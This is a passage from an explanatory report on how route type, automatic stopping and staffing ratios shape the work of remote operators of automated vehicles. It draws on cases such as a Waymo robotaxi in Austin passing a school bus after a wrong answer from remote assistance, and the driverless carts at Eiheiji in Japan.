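# How route type, automatic stopping and staffing ratios shape the work of remote operators of automated vehicles

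## What remote operators do and which design choices shape their task

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver within stated limits. Companies use these systems to run robotaxis and shuttles with nobody at the wheel. When a vehicle meets a situation outside those limits, such as a road that closed overnight or an object in the lane that the software cannot recognise, it needs a decision from a remote operator. Remote operators monitor, assist or drive vehicles over a wireless network, often from a control room far away. The difficulty of their work depends partly on the vehicle's technology and partly on service design, meaning the operating company's choices about routes, speeds, staffing, tasks and procedures.

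### One request, from stop to departure

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has described how one such request unfolded. On 12 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The street has two lanes in each direction, no central divider and a 35 mph limit. The weather was clear and the road dry, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. A school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

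The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The ADS then sent a prompt to remote assistance: “is this a school bus with active signals?” Another car passed the bus in the right-hand eastbound lane before an agent in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away, answered “No”. The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus, and none crashed.

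The ADS had detected the bus, stopped, and narrowed the uncertainty to a single question. The agent's only input was a one-word answer, and the ADS did all the driving before and after it. The answer was wrong, and it removed the reason for keeping the car stopped.

Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of the 2025/26 school year, and Waymo had issued a software recall in 2025. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported in November that the federal vehicle-safety regulator was looking into whether the recall had worked. Better detection might have made the January question unnecessary, but the car had stopped correctly without help. If a fix covers only the software's judgement, a wrong human answer can still reintroduce the error.

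Requests can also require more than a one-word answer. In a second case under investigation, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked, struck a student on foot and stopped in its traffic lane. The NTSB found that an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The student reported minor injuries.

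### Monitoring, assistance and driving

The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International last revised in 2021. It builds on the concept of the dynamic driving task, which covers controlling steering and speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, and planning manoeuvres from moment to moment. Remote driving is the “real-time performance of part or all” of that task by a remote driver. Remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle “information or advice” when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. Remote monitoring means watching vehicles and their data without acting on their movement.

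These definitions do not clearly cover every case. If a person draws a path around a parked lorry and the car follows it, the person has chosen where the car goes but has not steered it. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies such cases by which stage of the driving software receives the person's input. At the Sense stage, the software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will go. At the Plan stage, it picks a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, and works out a collision-free path and a speed profile. At the Act stage, it turns the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brake. The person is assisting if the vehicle processes their input only at Sense or Plan, because the ADS still performs the driving task, but is driving if the input goes to Act, directly to the controllers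 or actuators.

The drawn path counts as assistance by this test, as long as the ADS plans and executes its own movement from it. Less obviously, turning a steering wheel can count too. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has mistaken a shadow or a road marking for an obstacle. An operator with a wheel and pedals steers around the supposed obstacle or straight over it, as they would if they were in the vehicle. The software uses the steering as evidence of what the supposed obstacle is, then drives the vehicle itself. The operator's equipment therefore doesn't determine whether the task counts as assistance. The criterion is clear, but an outside investigator can't apply it without knowing how the vehicle's software uses the operator's input.

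How closely an assistant must watch depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the road, speed, weather and traffic conditions for which a developer designed the ADS. Within the ODD, the ADS avoids collisions itself, so an assistant who has approved a manoeuvre may turn to something else. But if the assistant marks an area as drivable where the ADS had detected an object, the ADS may disregard the object and enter an area it would otherwise have avoided, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Shi and colleagues make continuous monitoring mandatory in that case.

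| Activity | What the person supplies | What the ADS keeps doing | Need to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Attention, with no input to the vehicle's movement | The whole driving task | Watching is the activity itself |
| Remote assistance | Information, advice or permission, which the vehicle uses in sensing or planning | The whole driving task, though collision avoidance may fail outside the ODD | Continuous outside the ODD, optional within it |
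| Remote driving | Steering, braking and acceleration in real time | At most supporting functions, such as lane keeping | Continuous |

The Austin request does not fit this division well. The agent's answer had much the same effect as the drivable-area instruction, because it cancelled a precaution that the ADS had been taking, and a wrong classification can be dangerous even well inside the ODD. But a dry city street in clear weather appears to be an ordinary setting for a robotaxi, and the division would then give the agent no duty to keep watching after answering.

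Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation because, they argue, people can watch effectively only when they know what they are watching for. The term is still useful for describing how operators spend their working day. Andersson and Söderman (2024), in *Navigating the Challenges of Remote Operations of Automated Road Vehicles*, expect that in some organisations operators will mostly monitor, sometimes assist and rarely drive.

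When an ADS cannot continue, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually slowing and stopping, to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stationary state. EU rules, which the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) summarises, require this manoeuvre at the boundary of the ODD. The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. An ordinary stop, such as the Austin car's stop for a school bus, is not a minimal risk manoeuvre. That car stopped as a human driver should, and the request for help came afterwards.

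German law builds the operator's role around the minimal risk condition. The vehicle must enter this condition when it can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, when it reaches its system limits, or after a technical failure. It then alerts a "technical supervisor", who may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest another. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and may reject it if it would endanger somebody. Shi and colleagues class this supervisor as a remote assistant. A separate five-year ordinance has allowed remote driving in Germany since December 2025.

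The vehicle's ability to reject a suggestion is a safeguard against one that would send it into a cyclist it has detected. It helps much less with a question like the one in Austin, because an ADS requests a classification when its own is uncertain, which is also when it is least able to check the operator's answer.

Lawyers and engineers use the term “remote intervention” differently. In French law it covers activating or deactivating the system, ordering or approving manoeuvres, and changing routes or stops, while the ADS performs the whole driving task. Only an authorised person with a driving licence for that category of vehicle may do it, so who can do the job depends on how broad the definition is. Wolf and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Shi and colleagues discuss, use the term for a direct override that is neither assistance nor driving, such as ordering a safe stop or sounding the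 horn. From here on, remote intervention means any act by a remote operator that changes what a vehicle does. The “No” from Novi counts, as would remote steering, but the call to the emergency services does not.

### What a driver in the seat knows and an operator does not

Before answering a request, an operator has to build situation awareness, which involves perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. At a stopped school bus, the operator has to see the lights and stop arms, understand that children may be crossing and anticipate that one could step out from behind the bus.

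A driver in the seat does this continuously and mostly without effort. A remote operator works from data that the vehicle encodes and sends over a network to a workstation, which decodes and displays it. The picture arrives with a delay, which matters far more for steering than for answering a question.

Remote operators cannot feel the seat push against their backs as the car accelerates or the steering wheel tug on a rough surface, which makes speed hard to judge from a screen. This is a serious problem for someone driving remotely but hardly matters to someone looking at a stationary scene. Sound can be useful in both cases. Drivers often hear an ambulance's siren before they see the ambulance, and a horn or a shout can explain why traffic has stopped. Over a remote link, these sounds may be faint, mixed with the noise of the control room, or missing.

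A remote operator watching through a fixed camera cannot lean to see past a parked van, as someone in the car could. The scene also looks flatter, because people get a sense of depth from the way near objects shift against far ones as they move their heads. Cameras all round the vehicle can show the operator more than a driver would see, including the blind spots, but the operator then has to combine several pictures into one. EU rules require views of both the interior and the surroundings where a remote operator is part of the safety concept.

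The largest gap in a remote operator's information is probably what happened before they joined. A driver who pulls up opposite a school bus has watched it slow down, seen its signals come on and perhaps noticed children waiting. An operator who joins at the prompt sees only the current scene, possibly in a city they have never visited, and that scene may mislead them. In Austin, according to School Bus Fleet, other drivers were going past the bus, some of them before the request went out. To an operator who has just joined, moving traffic suggests that nothing requires a stop. The sequence of events cannot show that this influenced the agent, but seeing the preceding half-minute would have helped to correct such a false cue. A replay of the last few seconds could restore some of that history, but it would slow the operator's answer.

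Remedies of this sort all take up some of the operator's limited attention, so an extra camera view or map may improve situation awareness but also raise workload. Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to that person's capacity. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Andersson and Söderman warn that too little work is also a problem, because boredom, like fatigue, can lead to poor handling of critical situations, and operators need enough to do to keep their competence.

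### Choices that come before the shift

Better screens and microphones can narrow these gaps, but how often requests come and what kind of street they come from depend on decisions a company makes before it hires anybody. Satoshi Kitazaki, of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, diagrammed these dependencies in 2021 in the slides for the *Human Factors Breakout session*, which he moderated at a workshop of SIP-adus, the Japanese government's research programme on automated driving. He grouped the ODD, vehicle speed and "1:N" (one operator to N vehicles) as service design parameters, and the vehicle system and the remote system as system design parameters. The diagram also includes the design of the remote work and the training of operators. In his account, a service has to meet criteria for both safety and efficiency by adjusting both groups of parameters.

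These variables belong together because the same choices that make a service profitable also add to the operator's workload. A faster vehicle completes more trips in a day but leaves less time to deal with whatever appears in front of it. A wider ODD brings more customers and a greater variety of events. A higher N spreads one salary over more vehicles but leaves less attention for each. A company may be able to trade one against another, for instance by accepting a lower speed so that each operator can supervise more vehicles. Kitazaki titled the slide “my thoughts” and included no weights or thresholds, so it identifies variables to examine but not how much each one matters.

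Andersson and Söderman argue that the number of vehicles an operator can cover depends heavily on how often vehicles need help and how long each episode takes. How often they need help depends on how reliable the automation is in the places where it drives, so a staffing ratio means little unless the route is also known. They add that when a company ignores this connection, engineers design the vehicle first, the operator gets the “left-over” tasks, and people end up compensating for automation that does not suit its ODD. Their argument rests on experience from Swedish research projects and expert workshops, and they say their model still needs testing in actual system design.

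The SIP-adus materials from the same Japanese workshop include a presentation on how hard it is for an operator to stay aware of what an ADS can do when switching between different vehicles. A simple count of vehicles does not capture this difficulty. An operator may know that one model will refuse a dangerous suggestion and wrongly expect the same of the next.

The year before, in September 2020, HF-IRADS had sent regulators a blunter message in its position paper *Human Factors Challenges of Remote Support and Control*. HF-IRADS is a group of human-factors specialists from nine countries, working under the International Ergonomics Association. The paper went to two bodies of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), one concerned with road safety and the other, known as GRVA, with automated vehicles. Oliver Carsten wrote in *Human Factors in International Regulations of Automated Driving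 Systems* that the group was formed because mainly lawyers attended the UN's road-safety forum and mainly engineers attended its vehicle-regulation forum, the two hardly interacted, and both lacked human-factors expertise.

The paper concluded that nobody should assume that remote handling is a viable backup for problems a vehicle meets under ADS control. It called for thorough study of different uses and a separate safety case for each application. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. The group also found a lack of evidence that remote operation on public roads could be safe, and called the proper design of the operator's work environment vital. GRVA's record of its September 2020 session reversed the paper's conclusion, describing it as presenting teleoperation as “a viable backup solution”. An expert from the ergonomics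 association presented the paper at the February 2021 session. The record of that session reports the warning correctly, and GRVA referred the matter to its working group on functional requirements.

This was expert judgement, not an experiment, and it covered a very broad class of activity. HF-IRADS counted breakdown support as remote assistance, permission to move or to leave a set path as “remote management”, and everything from limited path guidance to high-speed driving as “remote control”. Under Shi and colleagues' test, much of remote management would count as assistance, and so would path guidance. The lack of evidence in 2020 therefore mattered much more for some of these activities than for others. Since then Waymo has put remote assistance into daily use and Germany has written it into law, but neither fact shows that remote assistance is safe.

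The demand for a separate safety case for each application has held up better, because a remote operator's yes-or-no answer carries less risk on a closed track at walking pace than beside a school bus. International rules still lack basic definitions. UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a proposal for the next version of the UN regulation on ADS, counts 19 references to remote functions in the current text and finds a definition for only one of them, remote termination.

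HF-IRADS listed service design, including the definition of a service's ODD, among the subjects of its paper. Three service design choices affect the operator's task most. The route determines which events can occur. It may be a dedicated track that wholly or largely excludes other motor traffic, as on the former railway line at Eiheiji in Japan, or a public road with mixed traffic. Whether the vehicle slows or stops before the handover, the transfer of a decision or of control from the ADS to a person, affects how long that person has to understand the scene. The vehicles-per-operator ratio, the number of vehicles in service divided by the number of remote operators on duty, affects how often a request reaches an operator who is already busy with another vehicle.

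## Dedicated tracks: fewer kinds of event and lower speeds

Keeping cars and lorries off a route can reduce how often an automated vehicle needs help, how many kinds of situation it meets and how fast those situations develop. When requests are rare, the operator has more free time, and two vehicles are less likely to need attention at once. If only a few kinds of event can occur, the operator can learn a procedure for nearly all of them. When events develop slowly, the operator has longer to understand the scene before it gets worse.

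A route can offer some of these advantages without the others. On a fenced intercity railway, events are rare and of few kinds, but a train at full speed travels a long way while someone identifies what is on the line. A vehicle on a busy footpath may meet an obstruction every few minutes, but always at walking pace. Low speed can even increase the number of encounters per trip. A 2 km trip takes ten minutes at 12 km/h and only three at 40 km/h, so more people can step in front of the slower vehicle.

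### The path at Eiheiji

In Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, central Japan, a disused railway line is now a 6 km path for pedestrians and cyclists called Mai Road. From December 2020 the town ran carts with no driver aboard on about 2 km of the path, between Aratani and Shihi, near the gate of a large Zen temple. *AIST's efforts toward social implementation of automated driving mobility services* (Kato, 2021) describes how AIST, the Japanese research institute where Kato works, converted Yamaha electric carts for the service.

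The carts steered by following the magnetic field of a cable laid along the path, and radio tags on the route controlled speed and braking. A laser scanner and cameras detected obstacles. AIST chose cable guidance, an old technology, partly because satellite positioning and laser scanners work poorly among trees, and cameras work poorly in snow. A cart that follows a cable is less likely to lose its position, which is one possible reason for calling a person.

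The route was also simple. *基準緩和認定実例（実用化）*, a case file from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the driving as straight ahead only, with no traffic signals, so a cart never had to choose a lane, turn across oncoming traffic or interpret a light.

The ODD narrowed the task further. METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023), an announcement from the economy ministry, lists the conditions:

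- The cart is on the cable and can detect its magnetic field.
- The automated system drives at 12 km/h or less.
- Heavy rain, snowfall, dense fog or darkness does not prevent the cart from detecting pedestrians.
- The surface is not frozen or otherwise unstable.
- No emergency vehicle is on the route.

The speed limit affects only how fast events develop. At 12 km/h a cart covers 3.3 metres a second, compared with 11 metres at 40 km/h. The weather conditions mostly reduce the variety of events, but they also create a new decision because they give no figure for rainfall or visibility. Rain is too heavy when the cart can no longer detect people, and someone or something has to notice when that happens. METI's *令和４年度自動走行ビジネス検討会 自動運転移動・物流サービス社会実装 WG* (2022) summarises a December 2022 meeting at which a committee member remarked that judging the ODD correctly across varied weather looks technically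 easy but is partly hard. An operator can cancel the service before the first departure, but if the weather turns during a trip, the cart itself has to recognise the limit and stop.

AIST tested this behaviour before the carts were approved to drive themselves with a remote person on standby. Engineers took the carts outside the ODD by cutting power to the cable, moving a cart off the cable, simulating fog and rain, making a tyre slip and playing an approaching siren. The carts had to respond with a minimal risk manoeuvre, which here meant stopping. Tests within the ODD included a pedestrian stepping out, a person lying on the path, bicycles overtaking and cutting in, fixed obstacles, and debris covering a sensor. The carts had to stop for these too, as part of normal driving. Kato reported safe control in every test.

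His whole list fits on one slide, and the response to every item is to stop. An operator on this route would therefore mostly have to work out why the cart has stopped and decide whether it may go on. On a city street the operator might also have to choose a way round the obstacle, but this cart follows a cable when it drives itself, so it cannot go round.

### From watching carts to standing by

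The town and AIST reached driverless service in steps that Kato and the two ministries documented. The table uses SAE's levels. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. At Level 3, it does all the driving within its ODD, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, it also brings the vehicle to a safe stop without human help.

| Start | Carts per operator | Person in the cart | Remote operator's part |
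|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018, trial | Two | Safety driver | Watched both carts constantly, checked boarding, pressed the departure button |
| August 2020, trial | Two | No staff | Watched both carts with no driver aboard as a backup |
| December 2020, paid service at Level 2 | Three | Attendant in the back seat, not a driver | Watched all three carts constantly |
| March 2021, Level 3 | Three | No staff | No longer had to watch constantly, but had to be ready to take over |
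| May 2023, Level 4 | Up to three | No staff | Monitored the service, with no duty to drive |

Even at the start, in 2018, the remote operator typically only checked that passengers had got on and off and then pressed a button, Kato wrote. The later steps mainly changed how closely a person had to watch and who would act if the automation failed. We can learn less from the 2018 trial because a safety driver in the cart could correct whatever the remote operator missed. The August 2020 trial was the stricter test of one person handling two carts.

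For the paid service, the operator worked from a base in a ramen restaurant's building. According to MLIT, each cart had four outside cameras and one inside camera, and the system switched between two communication links depending on signal quality. The ministry required the operator to have a view comparable to a driver's at all times.

Eiheiji, sometimes cited for its ratio of one operator to three carts, is much more relevant to supervising three slow carts that stop themselves than to watching three constantly. The public Level 2 service, in which the operator had to keep all three carts under observation, ran from 22 to 25 December 2020, closed for the winter, and reopened on 1 March 2021. Level 3 service began on 25 March, so the public Level 2 service ran for at most 28 days. For the next five years, whenever the service ran, the carts were supposed to detect when they had reached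 their operating limits.

Level 4 removed the last driving duty. METI's *Automated Driving Vehicle Approved as Automated Operation Level 4 System* (2023) states that the approved system needs no driver in the cart or at a remote location, because it can stop safely by itself in an emergency. When the service opened on 28 May 2023, it still had a person in the control room, and The Japan Times reported that one remote monitor managed up to three carts.

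One operator still oversaw three carts even after operators were no longer responsible for driving. AIST had earlier developed a monitoring system designed for up to ten vehicles, and it ran ten during the 2019 spring holidays to test peak demand. The town had little reason to run that many at ordinary levels of demand. Eiheiji Town's *推薦調書（実装部門）*, an award nomination, put daily ridership at 9.9 people in fiscal 2021, when the pandemic was holding numbers down. The choice of three carts therefore doesn't show how many one operator could have handled.

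### How dedicated the path was

Pedestrians and cyclists continued to use Mai Road. The Fukui Prefectural Public Safety Commission's *対象者許可票* (2023), the permit for the Level 4 service, describes a path with no ordinary vehicles and few pedestrians or cyclists. A cart left about 1.5 metres clear on its right, whether moving or stopped. This gap helps both cyclists and the operator, because a stopped cart does not block the path while the operator works out what happened.

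The other 4 km were harder. Kato's map of the full 6 km shows 12 places where the path crosses public roads, not counting a national road at Aratani. The town had installed corner mirrors and retractable bollards at two locations. Eiheiji Town's *自動走行１ヶ月連続実証実験のお知らせ* (2018), a notice to residents about a month-long trial on the full route, warned that the carts would cross ordinary roads. The town put a driver in each cart and stationed guards along the way where necessary. When the driverless service began on the southern 2 km, the plan for the rest of the route still included a driver on board.

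Where the path crosses a road, carts again meet cars travelling at ordinary road speeds, and drivers may stop, slow down or wave the cart through. In 2024, Level 4 carts still could not cross intersections, for technical and legal reasons, according to *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024), a Jiji news agency report published by Arab News. A town official wanted more flexible permits that would let the person managing operations decide whether a cart could cross.

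The full route takes half an hour at 12 km/h. With 12 crossings, each cart would need a decision every two and a half minutes on average, so an operator with three carts would face one every 50 seconds. Two requests would sometimes arrive together. The operator's job would change from quiet monitoring to frequent judgements about traffic, even though the carts and their top speed stayed the same.

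A short route is easier to survey and map, but it is not a dedicated track if other drivers can use it. In January 2026 a Level 4 bus began carrying passengers over 700 metres of ordinary road in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, at up to 40 km/h. The route is about a third as long as Eiheiji's, but Moriwaki (森脇, 2026) reported in *レベル4自動運転バス、千葉県柏市で営業運行開始…東大キャンパスへのシャトルバスに* that a crew member sits in the driver's seat.

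### A parked bicycle

On a Sunday in October 2023, five months into the Level 4 service, a cart with four passengers hit a bicycle parked beside the path. AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* reported no injuries among the passengers. Arab News later reported that the cart had struck a pedal because its camera had failed to recognise the bicycle. The town suspended the service and restarted it in March 2024, after improvements to the carts' recognition.

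A parked bicycle is not unusual on a cycle path, and AIST's test list included both bicycles and fixed obstacles before the Level 3 approval. Restricting a route reduces the kinds of object a cart can meet, but objects of each kind still vary in position, shape and lighting. A cart may stop reliably for a bicycle in its way and still clip a pedal that sticks out at the edge.

The collision also shows that counting requests for help can understate how much help a vehicle needs. A cart that does not recognise an obstacle will not stop for it or alert anyone. Level 3 and Level 4 relieved the operator of constant watching on the assumption that the cart would detect its own difficulties. That assumption failed here, and only someone looking at the right camera view at the time could have intervened. Constant watching would have offered some protection, though a pedal is hard to spot on one of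 several video feeds. Low speed probably did more to keep the damage slight.

The operating record is too short to show how often such failures happen. MLIT's case file, which covers the year from April 2021, lists no near misses up to that point. The 2023 permit provides for three round trips an hour from 10 am to 3 pm at weekends and on holidays. If that timetable covers all the carts together, they ran about 60 km on a full day, and no more than a few thousand kilometres of scheduled Level 4 service before the collision. One minor contact in that distance could happen with a very good system or a rather poor one.

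The Level 4 service was suspended on 31 March 2026. Momota (桃田, 2026), in *まさかの休止！運転手のいない｢自動運転レベル4｣先駆的だった永平寺町の事業が休止を決断したワケ*, noted that national ministries had used Eiheiji to test both the technology and the law. Money had been a problem for some time. An adult fare was 100 yen, so a seven-seat cart took at most 700 yen a trip, and in 2024 an official at the operating company told Jiji that fares were "not nearly enough" to cover its costs.

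One resident wanted the carts to reach supermarkets and hospitals, and found them slow compared with cars and buses. Meeting both wishes would probably have required higher speeds and more road crossings, making the remote operators' job harder. At the 2022 METI meeting, a committee member had already acknowledged that Eiheiji's very limited ODD would not be enough for wider use.

### Automated trains and the loss of practice

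Railways have separated vehicles from other traffic for far longer than Eiheiji has, and they show that separation does not necessarily eliminate the need for control-room staff. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, written for the EU research partnership Europe's Rail, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) studied the move to trains that drive themselves with a driver still in the cab. They looked at both the driver and the staff who manage traffic across the network.

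An analysis of train drivers' tasks in Sweden found that their job shifts towards supervising the system, which exposes them to more boredom, fatigue, underload and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation involving several railway roles, however, workload rose for traffic controllers and network controllers. The information from the automated trains did not fit the controllers' existing traffic management system and procedures. Their extra work came from coordinating trains, so fencing off the track would not remove it.

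The operator at Eiheiji, like the train driver, supervised automation that seldom needed correcting, but also had to keep track of several vehicles, as the controllers did. On Mai Road these vehicles had to pass one another at waiting places. AIST had developed a control system for the passing, and the line had three carts, so keeping track of them was probably light work.

Passengers also create work for the remote operator, even on a dedicated track. Dressler and colleagues report a survey of 519 people in which acceptance was markedly lower for trains with no staff aboard, partly because the absence of staff worried respondents. The researchers consider robust remote assistance essential to public trust in automated trains. At Eiheiji, the inside camera and the boarding checks gave the operator a similar role. With so little traffic outside, an unwell or confused passenger may have been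 one of the more likely reasons for the operator to step in.

Even so, the work would not have filled a shift. The 2023 timetable implies about 30 departures in five hours, counting both ends of the line. If the operator still checked each one for a minute, the checks would take a tenth of the time. The operator would spend the rest watching and waiting, which is the shortage of work that Andersson and Söderman warn about. Long breaks also make it harder to stay in practice. Eiheiji's carts normally stopped for the winter from late December to the end of February, and the 2023 collision halted them for about five months.

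The rail evidence makes this worry credible but doesn't show how large the effect is. The Swedish finding comes from a desk study of how tasks would change, which identified a risk but did not measure drivers' performance. The trains in both studies had drivers aboard, and neither study tested how well a remote operator handles a first emergency after months of uneventful work.

Loss of practice probably matters less on routes with low speeds and few kinds of event. If a cart can stand on a footpath with room for people to pass, an operator who has forgotten a procedure has time to look it up. Operators also have less to forget if they need only a few procedures. A fast train on a fenced line leaves far less time to respond, even if its emergencies are just as rare. The danger is therefore greatest where a company has made events rare without also lowering speeds or limiting the kinds of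 event.

Adding vehicles would give each operator more real events to practise on, but more requests would overlap. AIST's plans for Level 4 included studying what remote operators should do besides driving, and passenger service or fleet work could keep them alert. Neither would prepare them for an emergency that almost never occurs. A company has to stage drills for that, and some should begin without an alert, since the cart that hit the bicycle had not detected anything in its way.

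## Mixed traffic: ambiguous scenes and other people's behaviour

On a public road, far more than on a dedicated track, the right response to a vehicle's request for help depends on what other people are about to do. A van with its hazard lights on may pull away in ten seconds or stay all morning. Automated driving systems handle most traffic unaided, so the scenes that reach an operator tend to be ambiguous.

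### Seven kinds of request

Requests on public roads fall into seven broad classes. The last column of the table gives the least intervention that would normally resolve each.

| Situation | What the operator must perceive | What they must infer | What they must decide | Advice or driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Cones, temporary signs and markings, workers | Which signs and markings now apply, and where the open lane leads | Whether to enter, and by what path | Advice for a short, clear layout; driving for a long or confusing one |
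| Blocked lane | The obstruction, the space beside it, oncoming traffic | Whether the obstruction will soon move | Wait, go round or turn back | Advice, such as a drawn path |
| Unclear object | Shape, size, movement, lights | What it is, and whether a traffic rule applies to it | Wait, proceed or avoid it | Advice, often a one-word classification |
| Hand signals | The person, the gesture, any uniform or sign | Whom the gesture addresses, and with what authority | Obey, wait or disregard | Advice, if the ADS can make the movement |
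| Emergency scene | Responders, their vehicles, injured people | Where responders need room | Stay, clear the way or call for help | Advice and phone calls; driving if the ADS cannot move the vehicle |
| Passengers | Cabin video and voices | Whether somebody is ill, confused or in danger | Talk, stop or send help | Advice on where to stop |
| Sensor fault | Fault reports, missing or degraded views | Whether the remaining sensors are good enough | Continue, stop or send a technician | Advice; driving only if the necessary cameras still work |

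When a stopped van blocks the lane, the operator can usually find the van and the gap beside it within seconds. Deciding whether to cross the centre line is harder, because it depends on whether the van's driver is about to return. Once the operator decides to cross, they only need to draw a path, which the ADS can follow while watching for oncoming cars.

Emergency scenes call for a wider range of skills. A fire crew may lay a hose across an open lane or need a vehicle to leave a spot where it could otherwise have waited. Waymo (2026) assigns coordination with emergency responders and work after collisions to a separately certified Event Response Team based in the United States. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only that team could move a stopped vehicle. Specialists should handle these scenes better, but bringing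 them in adds a second handover if another agent takes the first request.

Requests about passengers may have nothing to do with the road. Waymo told Edward Markey, a US senator who investigated remote assistance in 2026, that its agents' tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or clean. A collapsed passenger can look much like a sleeping one on a cabin camera, so the operator may have to speak to the passenger before choosing where to stop.

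A sensor fault can stop both the vehicle and its remote operator from reading a scene, since both may depend on the same cameras. The operator may recognise a sign half covered in snow when the software cannot, but not if mud covers the camera lens.

### Why intent is harder to see than geometry

Geometry is the physical layout of a scene, such as where the cones are, how wide the gap is and how far a lorry sticks out. It usually doesn't change while the operator looks at it. The vehicle's sensors also measure it, so the ADS can check a drawn path against it.

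Road users reveal their intent through small, brief cues, such as a glance over the shoulder or a car creeping forward. Video compression can blur these cues, and an operator who joins late may miss them. Their meaning also depends on context. A worker raising a palm, for example, may be directing this car or the one behind it, or greeting a colleague. The ADS cannot measure which the worker means, so it has little basis for checking the operator's interpretation.

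People on the road also settle ambiguities by communicating. A driver who is unsure whether a pedestrian will cross can make eye contact, wave them on and see whether they step out. A remote operator can see the pedestrian but cannot make eye contact or wave, because the driver's seat is empty.

Network delay probably explains less of the difficulty. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 35 mph travels 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. Errors of that size are serious for someone steering, but the delay matters less for reading gestures, most of which last longer than a quarter of a second. However, a median doesn't show the longest delays, when the picture may freeze.

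The geometry of a scene is much harder to judge for someone driving remotely than for someone advising a stationary vehicle. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) surveyed 19 remote drivers at Vay, which runs a remotely driven car-sharing service. Eleven found braking challenging, largely because distance and speed are hard to judge on a screen with little physical feedback. Some also said they constantly had to work to anticipate pedestrians and cyclists. The survey did not test how accurately drivers read layouts or other people's intentions, so the claim that intentions are harder than layouts for a remote assistant to judge rests on reasoning about what the sensors can check.

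### Choosing between advice and driving

Ole Hans, who works on operational safety at Vay, and Benedikt Walter of the University of Stuttgart have proposed a method for deciding which kind of support an automated vehicle needs. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that robotaxi companies have chosen remote assistance mainly because it is simpler to build and fits easily into existing software. They would start from the ODD and list the situations that the ADS cannot resolve alone. To do this they use PEGASUS, a framework for testing automated vehicles that divides the driving environment into six layers:

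1. the road itself, including its lane markings
2. permanent signs, signals and other traffic infrastructure
3. temporary changes to the road or its infrastructure, such as roadworks and accidents
4. moving objects
5. weather and light
6. network coverage and digital information

For each layer, the developer asks what the ADS cannot do and whether information alone would get the vehicle moving again. If someone has to perform the driving task for a time, the vehicle needs remote driving. The developer then has to check that the network can provide the high bandwidth and low delay that remote driving needs throughout.

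Hans and Walter considered each layer for an automated lorry that travels between depots, mostly by motorway. They preferred remote driving for temporary changes and preferred assistance where coverage is poor. For weather, they preferred remote driving in low visibility and assistance for planning a different route. Moving objects usually leave too little time for either, so the ADS must handle nearly all of them itself.

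Suppose such a lorry meets 200 metres of roadworks on the street between its depot and the motorway. A crew has closed the lorry's lane, and a worker with a stop/slow sign lets traffic through from each end in turn. The permanent road and its signs pose no problem, so the difficulty starts at the third layer. Cones lead across the centre line, which the lorry would normally never cross, and the worker's sign overrides the usual rules.

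The lorry stops. An assistant confirms that the sign now shows “slow”, checks that the last oncoming car has passed, and marks a path between the cones. The ADS drives the path and brakes if a worker steps out. The assistant only needs to provide information, because the ADS can do all the driving once it is told which rules apply.

Now suppose the roadworks run for three kilometres, with old and new markings on the same surface. A remote assistant would have to keep correcting the ADS, probably with a stop each time. A remote driver could take the lorry through in one go, so under this method, remote driving is the better choice. But if the mobile signal fades halfway, the better choice is again remote assistance, or a route that avoids the roadworks.

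Remote driving also has a drawback in the fourth layer that the method does not show. The ADS still monitors for workers stepping off the verge while an assistant advises, but a remote driver who takes over must watch for them on delayed video, unless the vehicle keeps an automatic braking system that can override the driver.

The preference for remote driving in roadworks rests largely on the assumption that remote assistance works only when the vehicle is stationary. Hans and Walter reasoned from the definitions of the two systems without running a trial, and they name city driving as a subject for later research. Vay also has a commercial interest in the answer. The order of questions is still useful because a company that follows it identifies the situations before buying the equipment.

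Companies can also combine the two. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote workers occasionally drive its cars at up to 10 mph. Such a speed limit makes steering errors less dangerous but would make the three-kilometre example very slow.

### The first 200 kilometres

Two field studies at Vay in Las Vegas show how long remote drivers take to develop the basic skills. The drivers sat at a station with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and heard street noise through headphones. They did all the driving themselves, without an ADS. They drove electric Kias on public streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather.

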